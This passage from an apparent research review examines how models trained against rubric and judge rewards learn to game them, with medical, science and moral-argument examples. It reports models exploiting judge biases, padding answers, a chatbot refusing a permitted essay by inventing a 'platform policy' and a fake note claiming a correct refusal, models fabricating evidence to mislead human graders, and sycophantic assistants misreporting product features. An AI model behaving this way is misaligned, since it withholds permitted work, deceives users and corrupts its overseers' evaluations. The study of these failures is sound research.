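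The researchers tried four features on each of two tasks, following instructions and answering medical questions. In six of the eight runs, the model learned to collect the bonus while the first judge's score levelled off or fell. In the other two, the model never began to exploit the bonus, which they tentatively attributed to how rarely it produced those features initially.

They dated the start of hacking to the step at which the bonus had clearly opened a gap between the two scores and the feature had become common among high-scoring answers. They also calculated an odds ratio from the first 60 steps, before hacking began. A ratio of 1 means the feature was equally common in good and bad answers, and a ratio below 1 means it was more common in bad ones.

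| Rewarded feature | Task | Odds ratio | Hacking begins at step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blessing phrases | medical | 1.02 | 68 |
| Particular words | medical | 0.91 | 91 |
| Particular words | instructions | 1.09 | 116 |
| Particular format | instructions | 0.86 | 301 |
| Self-praise | medical | 0.57 | 460 |
| Self-praise | instructions | 0.53 | 478 |

Within each task, the more a feature was associated with good answers, the sooner the model learned to exploit it. Wang and colleagues suggest that training reinforces whatever usually appears in good answers, so such a feature spreads early and the model soon learns that it raises the reward. However, none of the ratios is far above 1, so the six runs mainly show that a model is slow to learn tricks that tend to come with bad answers. The runs also involve only one small model.

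If the pattern holds in ethics, a judge of moral arguments would overrate a measured tone and a respectful mention of the other side, because these usually accompany good arguments. Training would push a model to exploit this early, and a developer reading the results would have trouble seeing anything wrong.

Self-praise took longest to appear but did the most damage. The medical model scored 42.8 on HealthBench before training and 47.4 after training without a bonus, but only 36.1 after training with the bonus for self-praise. With the bonus for blessing phrases it scored 43.2, so it lost most of the benefit of training but did not fall below its starting score. This agrees with the worked example, in which quality falls only when the favoured feature comes with a large enough loss. The instruction-following results fit the example less well, because all three hacked models ended below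 the untrained one, including the one rewarded for particular words.

The first judge in these experiments read a rubric, so a list of criteria doesn't protect a grader from hidden bias. The second judge's bonus could also have been added to an overall mark. CHERRL can't show which kind of grader has larger biases in practice, because the researchers chose how large the biases were.

Work by Wang and colleagues offers some hope of finding hidden biases during training. They built an agent that read the training logs without knowing which feature earned the bonus, and compared early answers with late ones to find habits that had become more common. It detected the hacking in all six runs and dated its start to within 16 steps in five of them. Simpler monitors that examined each step separately missed the hacking in three runs. The planted habits were fairly crude, though, and a gradual loss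 of substance in moral arguments would be harder to measure.

### Judges that reason before they score

A judge might be harder to fool if it had to reason before giving a score. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this on ordinary chatbot requests in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They had GPT-OSS-120B, the strong judge in the medical experiments, score about 164,000 answers from 0 to 9, then trained smaller judges to reproduce its scores. Some gave a score immediately, while others first wrote out their reasoning, which they had learned to do by imitating the large model's.

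All the judges gave a single overall mark under a few general rules. They were to put faithfulness to the request first, then consider qualities such as helpfulness and accuracy, and treat any answer written to trick the grader as very poor. The researchers trained three small chatbots against these judges for up to 1,200 steps. GPT-OSS-120B, which they called the gold standard, then graded the chatbots' answers to 1,000 new requests.

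Most chatbots eventually earned the maximum score from the judges that gave a mark at once, while their marks from the gold standard rose and then fell sharply, which is a familiar failure. A larger judge delayed the fall and allowed a higher peak, but neither the largest judge nor a penalty for drifting away from the original model prevented the fall.

With the larger reasoning judges, the gold standard's scores kept rising, slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then suddenly fast. A developer who saw only the two sets of scores would have concluded that reasoning had solved the problem.

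Liu and colleagues then read roughly 100 answers and found the same strategy throughout. In one case, a user had asked for at least 350 words on which habits to change to become successful. The chatbot, trained from Llama-3.1-8B, refused, claiming that a "platform policy" forbade writing essays. It then added a line marking the end of the response, a note saying that the response had correctly refused, and an invented policy that banned exactly what the user had requested. The judge, GPT-OSS-120B, gave this answer a 9. Repeated changes to the judge's instructions failed to stop the strategy from working.

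The trick also worked on a judge that wasn't used in training. On the creative writing questions of a separate test, GPT-4.1 preferred this chatbot's answers to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time. This ranked the chatbot above Gemini 2.5, even though it is a small model that often refuses to write. It did much worse on the test's technical questions, and the chatbots trained from the other two models didn't score as high.

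Part of the explanation may be that the reasoning judges had learned the gold standard's mistakes along with its reasoning. When Liu and colleagues trained reasoning judges on the gold standard's scores but not its reasoning, the chatbots again learned tricks that fooled only the training judge. In the three-part score, a chatbot that exploits a bias peculiar to the training judge loses marks from the reference judge, but exploiting a bias the two judges share raises its marks from both, which looks the same as an improvement in quality.

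As in the medical experiments, a judge's accuracy on ordinary answers poorly predicted its effect in training. The largest judge that gave its mark immediately scored higher for agreement with the gold standard (87.8) than the smaller of the two successful reasoning judges (85.9).

In one variant, Liu and colleagues had GPT-OSS-120B write a rubric for each request and gave it to the largest of the judges that marked at once, which then used the rubric to give an overall score. The rubric raised the judge's agreement with the gold standard from 87.8 to 89.7, but chatbots trained against the judge still hacked it in much the same way. The study didn't test a decomposed rubric, so its results can't rank one against either kind of overall mark.

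### People as graders

Human graders can be exploited in the same way, although the experiment that tests this most directly is now dated. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. They used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the reward approximates people's verdicts. Human evaluators then had three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program.

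People's approval of the models' work rose by 6 to 14 percentage points after training, but the work was hardly more often correct. On the story questions, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41% to 65% with one reward and from 47% to 70% with another. For programs, it rose from 30% to 48%. The models trained on story questions had learned to invent more convincing evidence and to defend a wrong answer without contradicting themselves. Models trained on actual correctness instead improved at the task and misled people far less.

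Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, re-examined the code and found that the training program had cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to settle the question. The reward model never received the stories. When they repeated one of the three set-ups with full stories and a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% with no sign of reward hacking. They didn't repeat the human evaluation. They accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and dispute only how much the original experiment reveals about ordinary training.

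The flaw arguably makes the experiment more like grading moral arguments. A reward model that hasn't read the story can only reward an answer for sounding right, and a grader of moral arguments never has a source text to check the conclusion against. The comparison is partial, since the grader can still check an argument's facts and inferences.

More recent evidence, independent of that experiment, comes from *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which studied shopping assistants before and after training for immediate user satisfaction. When the assistant had no information about whether the cheapest product had the feature a customer wanted, it said the product had it in 21% of cases before training and 85% after. When it had information that the product lacked the feature, the figure rose from 12% to 68%. Estimates of the model's internal beliefs suggested that it had stopped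 reporting the facts rather than become more confused about them.

OpenAI trained the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, a widely used model, with a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which are the simplest form of overall judgment. The company believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new model, and OpenAI gave their approval more weight than its testers' unease. Only the users' judgments had helped train the model, but the testers were also experts, so the episode can't show which difference better explains why the two groups disagreed.

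Moral advice can change the standard by which a person judges it. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) tested AI models on posts about conflicts between people. The writers asked whether they were in the wrong, and human readers had decided that they were, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases. In experiments, people who received such support became surer that they had been right and less willing to repair the relationship, whether they read a prepared answer or talked to a model. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) cites a similar result for politics, where conversations with a sycophantic model made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. Someone who grades advice about their own conflict may therefore approve of it partly because it has persuaded them, and asking them to grade it again would produce the same mark.

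## What happens when only the way of combining criteria changes

Optimization can exploit both kinds of grader, but the experiments described so far used different models, judges and criteria, so they can't show which kind is harder to exploit. A fairer comparison keeps the criteria, questions and training method the same and changes only how the grader turns the criteria into a score. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* makes that comparison in detail for medical advice and less fully for science, dialogue and writing.

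### Credit only for complete groups

The main alternative to a weighted sum in these experiments is conjunctive aggregation, which gives credit for a group of criteria only when an answer meets every criterion in the group. The ten criteria for Maya's case are already grouped into support, objections and coverage. Argument A meets every criterion in the first two groups, so its score stays at 0.6. Argument B misses one criterion in each of those groups, so it keeps only its four points for coverage and falls from 0.8 to 0.4.

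Under the weighted sum, an argument gains 0.1 by raising an objection, even if it never answers it. With groups, it gains nothing until it also states the objection fairly and answers it, and then it gains 0.3. Learning to meet one criterion raises the average score by the group's share of the total weight multiplied by the chance that the argument meets the rest of the group. If a model meets the rest of the objection group one time in ten, learning the remaining criterion adds 0.03 on average, and if it does so nine times in ten, 0.27.

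The total is still the sum of the group scores, so points in one group can make up for failure in another. Suppose argument C supports its conclusion, ignores objections and mentions everyone affected. It scores 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7, more than A. Adding four sentences to A, one for each coverage criterion, can raise its score to 1.0 without improving its reasoning.

*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses a stricter rule that blocks C's route. The rule sets the criteria score to zero if an answer fails any essential criterion or only partly meets two or more. If supporting the conclusion and answering the objection are both essential, B and C score zero and A keeps its 0.6, though A can still earn the coverage points.

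When an answer earns credit only by meeting every criterion in a group, all the answers to a question may score zero, and the question then provides no training signal. Larger groups also make it more likely that a judge's mistakes will deny credit to an answer that deserves it. If a judge checks criteria separately and wrongly rejects 10% of those that an answer meets, it will pass a fully correct answer only 73% of the time with three criteria and 35% of the time with ten.

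In ProRubric, the researchers' own method, a language model sorts a checklist of 20 to 30 criteria into two to five groups and rewrites each group as a short paragraph. Each paragraph ends with a failure clause, a condition that fails the group regardless of the rest of the answer. The judge then gives each group a single yes or no, which carries the combined weight of the group's criteria. In Maya's case, the objection group might fail if digressions obscure the reply, a fault that none of the ten criteria covers.

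One medical example concerns a user with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. ProRubric turned 32 criteria into four groups:

| Group | Weight | Example of what voids it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recognises the emergency | 59 | presents the situation as non-urgent |
| Explains possible causes | 118 | gives only harmless explanations |
| Describes the expected tests | 36 | omits scans of both regions |
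| Communicates clearly | 20 | uses unexplained jargon |

An answer that calls the situation non-urgent but completes the other three groups still earns 174 of 233 points, or 75%.

ProRubric also differs from an ordinary checklist because its instructions for rewriting the groups require descriptions that a judge can assess only by reading and understanding the whole answer. Each verdict is therefore a small overall judgment, so the method is closer to a rubric-guided overall score than its list of groups suggests.

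### The medical results

The researchers trained the small model Qwen3-4B three times with each reward. One judge supplied the training scores, and another, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, graded the finished models on coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the score on HealthBench's question-specific criteria, the kind rewarded in training. Appropriateness is the score on the physicians' held-out criteria, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly.

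| Reward used in training | Appropriateness | Coverage | Average length (characters) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Original criteria in conjunctive groups | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| Rubric-guided overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |

Grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. The rubric-guided overall score recovered slightly more, and both changes raised coverage. But every reward in the table left the model's appropriateness well below where it started. The researchers describe this as a trade-off, because the untrained model gives cautious answers that miss most requirements. Someone who trusts the physicians' criteria more than the coverage score would still prefer the untrained model.

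In a repeat of the experiment on 300 questions, appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 under the weighted sum in the first 50 of 300 training steps, but only to 50.3 under ProRubric. By the end of training, it was 23.8 under the weighted sum and 35.3 under ProRubric. Stopping at step 50 would therefore have preserved most of the original appropriateness under ProRubric but much less under the weighted sum.

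ProRubric also worked without all-or-nothing credit. A version that gave partial credit for each group reached 36.3, and one that merged all the criteria into a single group reached 36.9. The single-group version gave all eight answers the same score on about two thirds of the questions, so those questions contributed nothing to training. Its coverage was also lower, at 33.5. None of the successful versions scored criteria one by one and added up the scores.

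The rubric-guided overall score is the simplest of these alternatives because it needs no grouping or rewriting. Its three runs were almost identical, with a standard deviation of 0.1, compared with 2.7 for ProRubric. With a model twice as large, it reached 47.6, compared with 45.8 for ProRubric, about 41 for the original criteria in groups and 29.5 for the weighted sum. The untrained larger model scored 62.5. These results are evidence against adding up separate verdicts, but they don't support rubric-free judgment, because the researchers trained no model on it.

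### Edits that raise the score

The researchers also tested the rewards before any training. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases in ways that resemble what trained models do, and measured how the score changed on a 100-point scale.

| Edit | Weighted sum | Conjunctive groups | Overall score | ProRubric |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Name a checklist item without analysing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +1.4 | +2.2 |
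| Name only the topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −1.7 | −3.8 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −4.5 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −1.2 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 | +1.0 |

Under the weighted sum, naming an item raised the score far more than deleting the key advice lowered it, so a model could drop the advice, mention one more condition and still score higher. Naming an item raised the other rewards much less, and the remaining gains were too small to distinguish from zero. The overall score and ProRubric also penalized the needless test, although no original criterion forbade it.

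None of the four rewards fell by much when the key advice disappeared. With conjunctive groups, a likely reason is that many answers had already failed the relevant group and had no credit left to lose. That can't explain why the overall score fell by only 1.2 points. A judge that reads the whole answer may still fail to detect that the most important sentence is missing.

The trained models behaved much as the edits would suggest. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever," the model trained on the weighted sum replied with 10,890 characters and met neither of the physicians' two criteria. One criterion was that the emergency referral not be so wordy or indirect that it distracts the user from seeking care. The ProRubric model replied with 5,277 characters and met both criteria.

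### Length, weights and missing criteria

To test whether longer answers explained the low appropriateness score, the researchers halved the maximum length during training with the weighted sum. Answers became 42% shorter, but appropriateness rose only from 26.0 to 27.1. The shortened answers still averaged 6,800 characters, more than twice the untrained model's average, so length may still lower appropriateness even though a large cut wasn't enough to raise it much.

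Changing the weights didn't help either. When the researchers tripled the weight of critical criteria, removed credit for formatting and duplicates, and deducted points for needless tests, appropriateness was 25.3. A model in training can respond to new weights by finding other easy ways to earn points. Weights also may not work as intended when judges give graded scores. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) notes that equally weighted criteria can contribute unequal gains, because the gap between a judge's scores for success and failure is larger on some criteria than on others.

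Another control added a penalty for drifting from the original model. With the weighted sum, a strong penalty brought appropriateness back to 49.3, but mostly by preventing the model from learning. A moderate penalty worked better with ProRubric, giving 48.0 for appropriateness and 30.5 for coverage, compared with 27.9 and 27.7 for the weighted sum. The researchers had predicted that ProRubric would still lead by at least five points under the strong penalty, but it led by 4.3.

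Imitation had a very different effect from reinforcement learning. Appropriateness rose to 66.3 when the model learned to copy answers supplied with the rubric dataset, each chosen as the best of six by rubric score. Mild selection by a rubric can therefore produce useful examples, but the quality of the answers available before selection may also explain some of the result.

All these controls left the criteria unchanged. When the researchers added one criterion, requiring the answer to address the question, stay in scope and suit the user, the weighted sum rose to 34.2, almost as large a gain as it got from grouping. The same addition raised ProRubric to 43.1 and the rubric-guided overall score to 44.1. The researchers exclude these results from their main claim because the new criterion closely resembles what the physicians' criteria check. For developers, though, the results suggest that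 adding a missing criterion and changing how the verdicts are combined complement each other.

### The result changes by domain

To compare domains, the researchers scored answers to 200 questions from each domain on four general criteria. An answer should deal with the main request first, suit the user's context, include only helpful material without repetition, and separate supported claims from uncertain ones. The researchers also showed two judges pairs of answers without a rubric and asked which answer in each pair was better. The last two columns give the share of decided comparisons in which each judge preferred the untrained model to the one trained on the weighted sum.

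| Domain | Untrained score | Change, weighted sum | Change, ProRubric | Untrained preferred: DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Untrained preferred: GPT-5.6-luna |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medicine | 50.0 | −28.9 | −15.6 | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | 52.2 | −11.2 | −3.7 | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | 45.6 | −7.1 | −0.3 | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | 38.9 | +16.0 | +24.3 | 0.0% | 1.4% |

In dialogue, the rubric-guided overall score again recovered most of the loss, beating the weighted sum by 5.1 to 5.9 points across three runs. In science, it gained only 0.5 to 3.2 points. Neither keeping the original criteria in groups nor rewriting them one by one did better in science, but ProRubric gained 7.5 points on average.

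The researchers suggest that science criteria are harder for a judge to handle all at once. A criterion may ask for a threshold energy derived from a conservation law, which a model can't satisfy by mentioning the term. Of 300 edits that only named an item, 195 left the science score unchanged. But adding correct, unrequested material still raised the score by 10.8 points, so a model could gain by writing more.

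Science rubrics also had fewer criteria, about 7.5 per question compared with 27 to 32 in the other domains, and included negative weights. With only four domains, the experiment can't separate the effect of the subject from that of the rubric's design.

Writing is the clearest exception to the claim that weighted sums make answers worse. Both judges almost always preferred the trained model to the untrained one. The rubric-guided overall score did better still in its single run, reaching 66.0 against 58.4 for the weighted sum. Unrequested material raised the writing score by 18.9 points, nearly as much as in medicine, so the model had an incentive to pad there too. The researchers leave open why padding did so little damage. The untrained model may have written so poorly that almost any elaboration helped.

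### Comparisons with graders that have no list

In 2025, Gunjal and colleagues compared a weighted sum of criterion scores with a rubric-guided overall score. They found that the overall score worked better and warned that fixed weights can be brittle. However, GPT-4o-mini graded answers both in training and in the HealthBench evaluation, so answers that exploited its grading errors could have raised both scores.

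Their results also show how much a rubric's content matters apart from its form. The model trained with a rubric-free judge scored 23.9% on HealthBench, or 31.7% when the judge could also see a reference answer. Training with a rubric led to 32.0% when the rubric was written without a reference answer and 35.9% when it was written with one. In this medical test, giving the judge a reference answer helped about as much as giving it a rubric written without one. Moral questions rarely have such an answer, so the more relevant gain is from 23.9% to 32.0%, though it may not carry over to moral arguments.

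A judge with no checklist also did badly in work by Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025), *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*. They trained a model to follow instructions using three versions of the grader. In the first, a 72-billion-parameter judge scored each item on a checklist, with small programs checking items such as required words, and a formula took the weighted average. In the second, the same judge gave one overall mark without the checklist. The third used Skywork, a separate reward model trained on preferences between answers.

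| Training signal | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (starting model) | 78.1 | 71.4 | 42.8 | 36.2 |
| Judge without a checklist | 76.1 | 70.3 | 44.4 | 33.4 |
| Skywork reward model | 82.0 | 69.5 | 50.3 | 41.5 |
| Checklist | 84.1 | 75.3 | 48.4 | 37.1 |

The first two tests measure how well answers meet stated requirements. The other two compare whole answers, and the figures here adjust for style or length. The checklist beat the same judge working without a checklist on all four tests. Against Skywork, a different kind of overall grader, it won the first two tests and lost the last two. The paper's title is therefore too broad, because the checklist clearly beat only one of the two kinds of overall grader.

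In one example, the task was to translate a greeting into Spanish. One answer was correct and the other was garbled text in several languages. Without a checklist, the judge gave both answers 100 points. With a checklist covering accuracy and completeness, it gave the correct answer 95.2 and the garbled one 0.

This comparison provides only limited evidence about optimization pressure, because the researchers generated and ranked all the answers before training, so the model couldn't keep producing new ones to test the grader. Even so, early versions of the model sometimes wrote an overview of the requested response instead of the response itself. The researchers added a criterion to every checklist that the response answer the request directly, without excess material.

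*Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning and put more emphasis on rubric quality. In its mathematical model, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(score/β), where a smaller β means more optimization pressure. If scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and β is 0.1, about 63% of the trained model's answers come from the original top tenth. At that point, mistakes in ranking the best answers can ruin the result, even though mistakes in ranking poor answers hardly matter.

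Ordinary rubrics often can't distinguish between two very good answers. Zhang and colleagues had a language model compare answers that the current rubric rated highly, identify how they differed, and add or revise criteria to capture the difference. They compared the resulting rubrics with a reward model trained on overall preferences in medicine. The win rate below is against Qwen3-8B, with GPT-4.1 as the judge.

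| Reward | Win rate | HealthBench |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Preference-trained reward model | 26.8% | 30.4% |
| Rubric written from the question alone | 21.7% | 30.0% |
| Rubric refined with strong, varied answers | 34.4% | 35.1% |

The refined rubric won, unlike the ordinary one. Adding stronger answers to the reward model's training data raised its win rate to 30.7% but didn't improve its HealthBench score. The model was trained on only about ten thousand answer pairs. Zhang and colleagues note that others have used up to 20 million examples, so training on more data might have helped.

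Repeated refinement also delayed the decline in win rate. It began after about 60 steps for models trained on the initial rubrics or on rubrics refined once, and after about 160 for those trained on repeatedly refined rubrics. This comparison covers only rubrics, so it doesn't show when models trained on the preference-trained reward model would have started to decline. All the rubric rewards were weighted sums, and Zhang and colleagues expected that there were better ways to combine criteria.

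### Does the yardstick favour one side?

If researchers measure real quality by asking a judge which whole answer is better, a finding against rubrics may be circular, showing only that the two graders disagree. A model trained on a list will score worse with a grader that uses other criteria. Viswanathan and colleagues' results partly support this worry, because the checklist did best on tests that scored requirements and Skywork did best on tests that compared whole answers. But circularity doesn't explain why the checklist also beat the same judge's overall scores on tests of overall preference.

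Much of the objection doesn't hold for *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, because a judge checks the physicians' criteria one at a time. The measured decline therefore doesn't come from using an overall judgment as the standard. The same judge, reading the same answers, found that coverage had risen and appropriateness had fallen, so the difference came from the questions it was answering.

Those criteria still reflect a view of what matters, including a preference for clear referrals over long answers. A language model also applied them. On a separate set of physician-labelled answers, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's agreement with individual physicians was 0.62 on a scale up to 1, compared with 0.65 between physicians. On criteria about complex responses, the figures were 0.45 and 0.57.

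The size of the decline depended on the judge. A judge from the same family as the one used in training scored the untrained model at 78.0, the model trained on the weighted sum at 69.8 and the model trained on the rubric-guided overall score at 77.8, so by this judge's scores, training on the overall score did almost no harm. GPT-5.6-luna scored them all much lower, with the untrained model at 33.7, the weighted-sum model at 14.4 and the models trained on the three alternatives between 20.3 and 22.4. All three judges ranked the weighted sum below the alternatives, but the top-ranked alternative varied by judge.

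The disagreement in science is more serious because it concerns whether training made the answers worse. Across 300 comparisons, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model in 3 and the additively trained one in 262, with the rest undecided. GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model in 151 and the trained one in 15. Neither judge saw a rubric, and both were told to consider usefulness, relevance and unnecessary length.

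DeepSeek-V4-Pro's marks on the general criteria help explain its choice. The trained answers avoided redundant material 35 to 36 percentage points less often and suited the user's context 14 to 18 points less often, but they were more complete and slightly better at addressing the main request. When comparing whole answers, DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged the extra content to be worth the length, and GPT-5.6-luna did not. Each judge weighed completeness against length in its own way, so the verdict on whether the science model had declined depended on which judge the researchers used.

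## What changes when the thing graded is a moral argument

None of the optimization experiments described so far trained or selected a model on its moral arguments. The studies of moral and philosophical argument below test models and judges without optimizing anything against the judges' scores. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, used a test of conceptual argument only to examine models they had trained to avoid risk. Applying the medical or scientific findings to ethics therefore requires arguing from what moral rubrics contain and how well judges apply them.

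### What a philosopher's rubric rewards

*MoReBench*, published in October 2025, has 1,000 scenarios and 23,018 criteria. Fifty-three people with doctorates or professional experience related to moral philosophy wrote the criteria. A second expert revised each rubric, and the research team then reviewed it. In 59% of the scenarios a person wants advice, and in the rest an AI system has to decide what to do.

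Each criterion carries a weight from −3 (critically detrimental) to +3 (critically important) and belongs to one of five dimensions:

| Dimension | What it covers | Share of criteria |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identifying | relevant considerations and assumptions | 38.6% |
| Logical process | how the considerations combine to support a conclusion | 24.2% |
| Helpful outcome | the available actions and their implications | 16.1% |
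| Clear process | systematic, well-supported reasoning | 13.1% |
| Harmless outcome | avoiding illegal or harmful advice | 7.9% |

An answer earns the weight of each positive criterion it meets and the absolute value of the weight of each negative criterion it avoids. Its score is the points it earns divided by the total available.

The researchers checked whether the rubrics favour one side. For 30 cases, experts wrote high-quality arguments of about 500 words for opposite conclusions. The two sets averaged 0.53 and 0.55 out of a maximum of 1, a difference that chance could easily explain. This is good evidence that a rubric can grade moral arguments without an answer key. But nobody had written these arguments to score well, and even trained philosophers working carefully missed many of the available points.

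One of the published rubrics shows where those points are. The leader of a Himalayan expedition notices that Alex, the strongest climber, has early signs of altitude sickness. Turning back would cost the team its only chance this season to collect data that could help treat oxygen deprivation. The rubric has 20 criteria worth 51 points, which fall into five groups:

| What the answer has to do | Criteria | Points |
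| --- | --- | --- |
| Describe the situation, for example by identifying Alex as the strongest climber | 6 | 15 |
| Mention a particular consideration, such as the loss of grant money | 8 | 19 |
| Weigh at least two competing values | 1 | 3 |
| State a conclusion, justify it and show that it fits the values discussed | 3 | 8 |
| Avoid two faults, such as recommending that the team leave Alex behind with a colleague | 2 | 6 |

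An answer that described the situation, mentioned all eight considerations and avoided the two faults would earn 40 points, or 78%, even if it weighed nothing and reached no conclusion. Adding "the team should turn back" would raise its score to 84%.

By contrast, another answer might rest on a single reason: Alex is confused and can't judge the danger, so the leader has to judge it for Alex, and the data aren't worth risking the life of someone who can't properly consent to the risk. If this answer sets out the dilemma, the risk and what each option would mean (8 points), weighs safety against research and justifies its conclusion (11 points), and avoids both faults (6 points), it earns 25 points, or 49%. Many readers would think it the better argument.

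The dimension labels don't correct for this. All seven criteria labelled "logical process" in the climbing rubric concern particular consequences, and a sentence on each would probably satisfy a judge. The criterion about weighing competing values is labelled "identifying".

The whole set of rubrics has a similar slant to this one. Going by the published frequencies, criteria with negative weights carry about 10% of the total weight. Absence criteria carried 8.6% in the medical rubrics that made answers longer and worse when used for training. The two figures are only roughly comparable, because some positive criteria in *MoReBench* also require an answer to avoid something.

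Length raised scores even before anyone trained on them. The main results come from grading the reasoning that models write before they answer, and in all five model families the largest model scored lower than a smaller one. The researchers suspect that smaller models spell out more steps and so meet more criteria. When they calculated the score per 1,000 characters of average length, the largest model ranked first in four of the five families.

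That correction is reasonable for a test but would be a poor training target. An answer that met 20% of the criteria in 250 characters would score 80, while one that met 70% in 1,000 characters would score 70. A model trained on the corrected score would soon learn to write very little.

Judges also seem to grade moral criteria less accurately than medical ones. *MoReBench* compared judges with human experts on 7,176 verdicts, using a 100-point measure similar to the one in the medical study. The best judge, GPT-5, scored 77.5. GPT-OSS-120B, which the researchers adopted because it cost about one eightieth as much, scored 76.3. In medicine, GPT-OSS-120B scored 80.2, and the weak judge whose mistakes the medical model learned to exploit scored 76.3. The comparison is rough, since *MoReBench* reports the lowest score from five subsets of the data. Still, a judge that was fairly hard to exploit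 in medicine may be easier to exploit in ethics.

### When a list does as well as an argument

*MoReBench* reported that models reasoned rather poorly about morality. Zhu and Lazar challenged this in June 2026, pointing out that the philosophers had written rubrics while the models had written answers, so the two groups had done different tasks. They had seven models write rubrics for 100 of the dilemmas, then asked a judge how much of each philosopher's rubric the model's rubric covered. The last column gives the same models' scores for their ordinary answers to those dilemmas.

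| Model | Model's list | Model's answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0 | 70.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0 | 68.2 |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 86.2 | 53.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 85.7 | 54.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6 | 71.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83.1 | 58.4 |
| LLaMA 3.2 3B | 81.2 | 54.4 |

Zhu and Lazar conclude that models are significantly better at moral reasoning than people believed. The models know most of the considerations that philosophers list, but an open-ended answer doesn't include them all. This is a sensible reading of the numbers as evidence about what models know.

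Judging from these scores, a bare list of considerations could also satisfy much of such a rubric without any weighing of them, though Zhu and Lazar don't argue this. LLaMA 3.2 3B is a very small model, and its list came within eight points of the best one. Mistral 7B's list scored higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro's, although Mistral's answers scored almost 18 points lower. If listing considerations is this easy, a model in training will probably learn to do that before it learns to argue.

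The figures for lists somewhat overstate the danger because the judge had different instructions for lists and answers. It gave an answer credit for meeting a criterion, but gave a list credit if any item made the same evaluative point as the criterion. A list that includes "weighs Alex's safety against the research" therefore gets credit for weighing the two without doing so. A list also gets credit for naming a fault that an answer would have to avoid. Measuring the real danger would require submitting plain lists of considerations as answers and grading them under the instructions for answers. The 78% for the climbing rubric comes from reading the criteria, and a judge might be stricter.

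Model-written rubrics could make the problem worse. Even on the 100 dilemmas where the philosophers' lists seemed to contain the most unmatched points, Zhu and Lazar found 5,748 points that only a model's rubric covered and 2,542 that only the philosophers' covered. The models' extra points were often general. In one dilemma, a journalist could write an anniversary feature about a beloved band whose singer faces credible allegations of misconduct. Only the philosophers' rubric included the point that the rest of the band may be blameless, and only GPT-5.4's rewarded a suggestion to consult an editor or the newsroom's ethics policy. Advice to consult someone suits almost any workplace dilemma, so a model could learn to add it everywhere.

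### Specific criteria and general ones

Part of the gap between lists and answers comes from how the philosophers worded their criteria. Zhu and Lazar matched 5,181 pairs in which a philosopher's criterion and a model's made nearly the same point, then checked the same answer against both. Answers met the philosophers' version 81.4% of the time and the models' version 89.4%. The philosophers tended to add conditions. For example, one of their criteria required an honest assessment of whether a small dormitory room is a suitable and humane place for a large, active German shepherd. The model's version required the answer to consider the dog's welfare and whether dorm or campus life would suit it, but did not require honesty or mention humaneness.

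*MoReBench* instructed its philosophers to write criteria that most good answers would meet, whatever line of argument they took. GPT-5.4 checked all 11,450 criteria in the public half of the test against that instruction and rewrote those that failed it, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed the changes. 44% of the criteria changed, and the average score across 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

One of the original criteria, about a patient reluctant to take medication, required the answer to describe the bad precedent that habitually ignoring the therapist's advice would set. A good answer could easily leave that out. The new version only requires the answer to address the importance of the therapist's recommendation and the patient's reasons for hesitating. This is fairer to answers that argue differently, but much easier to satisfy with a couple of sentences.

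Zhu and Lazar rescored five models on the changed criteria alone. The average score rose from 58.5 to 96.3 for three strong models and from 54.1 to 94.4 for two small ones. A criterion that nearly every answer meets is harmless in a test of basic competence, but it provides almost no signal in reinforcement learning. So the specific criteria penalize good arguments that take an unexpected approach, while the general ones don't separate good arguments from mediocre ones.

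A looser criterion can pass an answer that discusses trade-offs at length but never shows why they lead to its conclusion. In one matched pair of criteria for an answer about a disputed scientific paper, the philosopher's criterion required the answer to show explicitly how its conclusion followed from its premises. The model's required it to explain how competing considerations weigh against each other. Claude Opus 4.6's answer failed the philosopher's criterion and passed the model's.

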